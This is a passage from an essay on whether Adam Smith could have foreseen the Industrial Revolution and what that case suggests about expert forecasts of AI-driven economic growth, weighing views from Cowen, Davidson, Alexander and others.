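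How much Smith's theory ruled out therefore depends on what we mean by the Industrial Revolution. For Wrigley, its key feature was that growth failed to slow down, and a theory with a ceiling on growth does rule that out in the long run. But a distant ceiling still allows cotton mills, railways and a doubling of incomes by 1860. Smith had a reason to expect growth to stop eventually, but much less reason to expect it to stop before any of that happened.

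### Ricardo and Marx

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey thinks the British economy of 1780 to 1860 was unpredictable because it was so new, and she compares the predictions of three economists with what happened. In 1776, Smith expected incomes to grow at a moderate pace through specialisation and trade, but national income rose nearly sevenfold in the next eighty years. In 1817, Ricardo expected landlords to take the gains, but rent fell from about 17% of national income in 1801 to about 8% in 1861. In 1848, Marx expected the owners of capital to take everything, but real wages rose by about 15% over the next ten or fifteen years and by 80% over fifty.

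The comparison is a little unfair to Smith, who never gave a rate of growth for incomes. The sevenfold estimate is also probably too high, because the growth rates Crafts uses in his work on steam imply that output rose a little less than fivefold between 1780 and 1860. That is still far more than *The Wealth of Nations* would lead a reader to expect.

Marx is the most useful of the three cases because he did not overlook industry. The *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 refers often to steam, railways and machinery, and Wrigley notes that Marx's generation saw clearly that output was rising fast and would probably go on rising. Marx still got wages badly wrong. Even if Smith had toured every new works in Britain and described them well, he might have made a similar mistake.

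But three wrong forecasts do not prove that a right one was impossible. McCloskey picked economists with famous theories, and each of them was applying a theory. Tucker, who had less of a theory, came closer to predicting what happened.

### Whether the theory is an excuse

These defences all take Smith's silence at face value, but DelliSanti (2021) argues in *The dynamism of liberalism* that Smith understood how dynamic market societies are and wrote about it guardedly. He accepts that innovation is largely absent from Smith's account of free markets, and that Smith can seem "oblivious" to it or sceptical of it, but he argues that this was not an oversight. If he is right, Smith's silence does not reflect a failure of insight.

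The evidence for DelliSanti's reading is thin. Its best support may be the early draft in which Smith called the fire engine's power new in nature, a phrase he later dropped. But Smith was not timid when he wrote about commerce, and he attacked merchants and manufacturers by trade throughout the book. Nobody can rule the reading out, because he had most of his unpublished papers burned shortly before he died. Even if Smith understood that markets encourage invention, he would not necessarily have foreseen an economy running on coal.

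If Smith meant what he wrote, historians can agree about his theory and still disagree about whether it excuses his failure to predict the Industrial Revolution. Wrigley treats the limit on land as a good argument that happened to turn out wrong because of coal. Mokyr is less forgiving, saying that some political economists expected progress to be temporary "largely on a priori grounds", even though they knew about the new machines. On that view, their theory was at fault because it kept them from learning from what they saw.

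A much older criticism supports the same conclusion. A 2026 column on Econlib, an economics website, traces it to the economist John Rae in 1834 (not the John Rae who later wrote Smith's biography). Rae objected that in Smith's system growth comes from saving and accumulating capital, and higher productivity follows more or less automatically. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to ask whether a particular invention might change the course of growth.

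Smith could have found the weak point in the argument about land. British brewers, glassmakers and salt-boilers had long been replacing wood with coal, and he knew that makers of glass and metals needed coal. He never asked how coal affected the limit set by soil and climate. Even if he had, he could not have known the answer, because it also depended on cheap engines that could drive a mill, which did not exist in 1776. John Stuart Mill had far more evidence in 1848, when Britain already had thousands of miles of railway, but he still argued that manufacturing must eventually face diminishing returns because its materials came from the land.

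## How the case is used in arguments about AI, and what follows from it

Writers on AI usually cite Smith as the expert who failed to see a transformation coming. *Smith, Watt, Marx, and AI That Will Not End Work*, a Substack essay, is typical of the popular version. It places Watt's workshop down the hall from Smith, who "could not have imagined" what Watt was building there, although Smith had left Glasgow before Watt thought of the condenser. The essay concludes that engineers are always building something that theorists have not accounted for. This objection also applies to the essay's own assurance that AI will not end work, since that is a theorist's forecast.

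Several of the more careful arguments rest on the general point that well-informed people have failed to foresee large economic changes. Smith is a vivid example, but these arguments do not use his case.

### Growth that Smith had never seen

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed Smith by name in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen from around the start of 2024. Patel pointed out that Edward Gibbon, whose history of Rome began to appear in the same year as *The Wealth of Nations*, thought humanity had been best off in the second century. A very clever person in 1776 could still believe that there had been almost no growth since the Romans, but Smith argued from the division of labour that much more was possible. Patel wondered whether Smith, reasoning the same way about an economy with billions of AI workers, would expect growth of 10% a year.

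Cowen said that 10% growth "was simply not conceivable" to Smith, because Smith had never seen anything like it, and that even 3% would have shocked him. He added that Smith paid attention to human bottlenecks and legal constraints, and might have expected them to slow AI down.

When Patel asked whether decades of 10% growth were plausible now, given how much growth had changed since before the Industrial Revolution, Cowen said they were not. He also doubted that the number would mean much, because the goods people buy change too much over decades for a growth rate to compare them. An economist who finds 10% growth inconceivable today may seem to be in Smith's position, so that such disbelief counts for little, but Cowen did not draw that conclusion.

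Cowen slightly underrates what Smith could conceive. Smith was willing to project American population growth of about 3% a year forward a century, and he thought the colonists were also getting richer, so total output there must have been growing by at least 3% a year. But he had never seen an old, fully settled country grow that fast.

The two men's views have since moved further apart. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel (2026) wrote that he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics changed his mind. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

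Cowen expects AI to raise American growth only from 2% to 2.5%, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, because he thinks 40% to 50% of the economy, including government, higher education and health care, will adjust very slowly. In Sana's podcast *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he said he would raise the estimate immediately if those institutions rushed to adopt AI, which he thinks is highly unlikely.

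Cowen expects people to look back in thirty years and feel that they have lived in two different worlds because of AI. He still doubts that growth will reach 10%, because he thinks hospitals and universities will change too slowly. Smith's example would be a fair reply if Cowen's only objection were that he had never seen such growth. To answer the objection he makes, a critic has to show that these institutions will change faster than he thinks.

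### Growth outside the observed range

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy makes the general point with growth rates instead of Smith. Davidson considers whether explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year, could happen by 2100. An obvious objection is that growth this fast has no precedent, since even China never sustained more than 10%. Davidson replies that this reasoning would have failed repeatedly in the past, because world output was growing by about 0.3% a year in 1400 and about 3% in 1900, and each rate was higher than any before it.

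He also proposes that growth sped up for most of history because more output allowed more people to live, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke this loop. Income per head in the leading economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2% a year. If AI systems could replace human workers, extra output could again produce extra labour, and growth could speed up again. AI would then loosen the limit set by the number of workers, much as coal, in Wrigley's account, loosened the limit set by land.

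Davidson also offers sceptics what he calls the "ignorance story", an argument that does not depend on this theory: growth has risen greatly in the past, we do not understand why, and so we should not rule out another rise. To rule one out, a sceptic would have to reject every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do without understanding why growth rose before.

Cowen draws the opposite conclusion from ignorance about growth. In his post *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, he notes that growth in North America has stayed close to 2%, for "somewhat mysterious reasons". He says anyone who cannot explain this should not be too confident in a prediction far from 2%.

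The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, since Davidson argues against giving explosive growth a negligible probability and Cowen argues against giving it a very high one. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, multiplying a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that it then causes such growth. In the outline of an appendix, he gives his overall figure as about 30%. Cowen calls his own figure of half a percentage point "very much a guess". They disagree mainly about which record to extrapolate, and Davidson concedes that the recent one deserves more weight for the near future.

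Davidson also looked at the most comprehensive survey he could find of experts' expectations for growth to 2100. Every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average less than 5% a year. But the organisers had shown them data only from 1900 onwards, had not mentioned advanced AI, and had not asked about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten. Their answers are a little like Smith's silence about the Industrial Revolution, because nobody had asked them about explosive growth.

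### Taking the plunge

In a March 2023 essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen drew a much bolder conclusion from failures of foresight. The essay, which the Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, does not mention Smith. Cowen writes that nobody foresaw much of what fossil fuels or printing would change when people first began to use them. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, including about predictions that it will destroy humanity, and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

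His premise is mostly right, though a little too strong. Boulton and Erasmus Darwin each predicted some of what steam would do, but neither foresaw anything like the whole change.

Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Not knowing what to expect from it would be no reason to feel safe.

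He also objects to using history as a base rate. Someone could say that none of the hundred major inventions since farming killed everyone, so the danger is about 0%. Someone else could say that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, so the danger is about 100%. The whole argument is then about whether AI belongs with the inventions or with the more intelligent species.

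Alexander is right about the fallacy, but Cowen had other reasons for going ahead. He argued that the stable period Americans had grown used to was ending anyway, that AI would bring immense benefits, and that waiting might hand the lead to China. These are real arguments, but they are also forecasts about the effects of AI, so someone who is radically agnostic about AI should doubt them too. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* made a similar point the next day, noting that saying AI will be as unpredictable as fire or printing is a bold prediction.

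Alexander's own rule for uncertainty has a problem too. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Applying the rule separately to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" gives probabilities that add up to 150%.

Slow economic growth would not mean that AI is safe either. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains from AI will arrive late because tasks that only humans can do limit the economy, as weak links limit a chain. But an attacker needs to break only one link, so AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system long before it doubled incomes.

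### Smith as a prophet

On 9 March 2026, the 250th anniversary of *The Wealth of Nations*, a co-founder of the Adam Smith Institute made the opposite point about Smith's foresight, arguing in The Spectator's *What would Adam Smith make of the AI revolution?* (2026) that he "foresaw" that technological progress, though disruptive, ultimately makes people more prosperous. The article applies this to AI, citing forecasts of 170 million new jobs by 2030 against 92 million lost, and recommends flexible labour markets and light regulation.

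This is partly right. Smith expected better machinery to make goods cheaper, and he wrote of a "universal opulence" that would reach the lowest ranks of the people. He also pointed out that more than 100,000 soldiers and sailors were discharged at the end of the Seven Years' War and found other work without great disorder. But he used that example to argue that free trade would not cause mass unemployment. He did not foresee power looms putting handloom weavers out of work, which is the article's example of the process.

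The Spectator piece says Smith foresaw the benefits of technology, and the Substack essay says he could not imagine Watt's engine, yet both conclude that AI will create new work to replace the old. Their evidence is that earlier technologies did not cause lasting mass unemployment, and that evidence does not depend on Smith. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether AI leaves people enough work that they can do better or more cheaply than machines.

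### What an expert's silence is worth

A simple calculation helps show how much Smith's example can support. Suppose an economic transformation is under way in 10% of situations, and that when none is, experts say nothing about one 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 situations, 100 contain a transformation and 900 do not, and experts are silent in 855 of the 900.

If experts are good at noticing transformations, they might be silent in only 20 of the 100 situations that contain one. Then 20 of the 875 situations where experts are silent contain a transformation, and their silence lowers the chance of one from 10% to 2.3%. If experts usually miss transformations and are silent in 80 of the 100, the chance falls only to 80 in 935, or 8.6%.

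| How often experts are silent when a transformation is under way | Chance of a transformation, given their silence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 95% | 10% |

Smith's case is a reason to move down this table, but a single case can't show how far. In the bottom row, experts are equally likely to be silent whether or not a transformation is under way, so their silence isn't evidence either way and the chance stays at 10%. The chance would rise above 10% only if experts were more likely to keep quiet when a transformation was coming than when none was, and nothing about Smith suggests that. Somebody who thinks the chance is 40% needs evidence about AI itself.

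Calm in financial markets can be uninformative in the same way. Yglesias (2026) notes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that others could invest on. Yglesias replies that most tips he has had from these people were optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. If they expect AI companies to do very well before anything goes wrong, rising share prices are not evidence against their worries.

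### The cases people leave out

People tell the story about Smith because an industrial revolution followed. The economists of 1676 didn't predict one either, but they were right, so nobody writes about them.

Looking only at transformations that happened is a reasonable way to measure how often experts miss them. But Smith is famous partly because he missed the Industrial Revolution, while Tucker, who expected much more from invention, is rarely mentioned. McCloskey's comparison of Smith, Ricardo and Marx has the same weakness, since it leaves out the people who did better. A fairer sample of observers in the 1770s would make experts' foresight look better.

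A fair count also has to include predicted revolutions that never came. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which people have said for decades is about twenty years away. He reposts his 2005 review of Ray Kurzweil's book on the Singularity and says the book anticipated nearly all the claims people are making now. Fusion is a good example of a late revolution, but Kurzweil's Singularity is a worse one, because he predicted it for 2045 and AI has come a long way towards it since 2005.

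There are other examples of poor forecasts. In 1950 *Popular Mechanics* predicted that housewives in 2000 would clean their waterproof living rooms with a hose. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. A decade later *Fortune* reported that the San Francisco Bay Area was 600 imaging technicians short. The shortage was of technicians rather than radiologists, but it gives little sign that AI has replaced the people who work in medical imaging.

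### Nobody is overlooking AI

When Smith published, steam did little except pump water, and hardly anybody predicted it would transform the economy. AI in late 2026 is in a very different position. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the Singularity "has already started" and is just very unevenly distributed.

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists some of the forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, though three doublings in a decade would require growth of only 23% a year.

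Because experts are predicting a transformation from AI, the earlier calculation has to start from a prediction instead of from silence. Suppose experts predict a transformation in 80 of the 100 situations that contain one, and in 45 of the 900 that do not. Hearing the prediction then raises the chance of a transformation from 10% to 64%. But if they raise a false alarm in half of the 900, the chance rises only to 15%, so for AI, failed predictions matter more than Smith's silence.

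The economists who expect slower growth have also considered AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises Jones, who thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but will add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Over several decades, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI removes nearly all the weak links, but he says nobody knows what will happen. (He went on leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, after finishing the paper.) Moll and Imas agree that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline.

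People who expect very rapid progress also disagree about the odds. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. They agree that the gap between their estimates is not huge, and that even a 20% chance requires a serious plan.

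Humility about forecasts counts against Kokotajlo's date and Douglas's doublings as well as against "extremely unlikely". It counts less against Moll and Imas, because the history of steam gives them some support. On Crafts's estimates, steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1800. An economist in 1776 who had never heard of Watt could have correctly predicted that steam would barely affect national growth for the next 15 years. Moll and Imas make a claim about a similar period, and they say explicitly that they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100.

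AI might still move much faster than steam did, because it can help to build its successors, while no steam engine helped to design a better one. Patel cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation group, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to the company's own use of AI. But faster research at an AI company does not by itself amount to faster growth in hospitals, universities and government, and we cannot tell from the experience of 1776 how long it will take for one to lead to the other.
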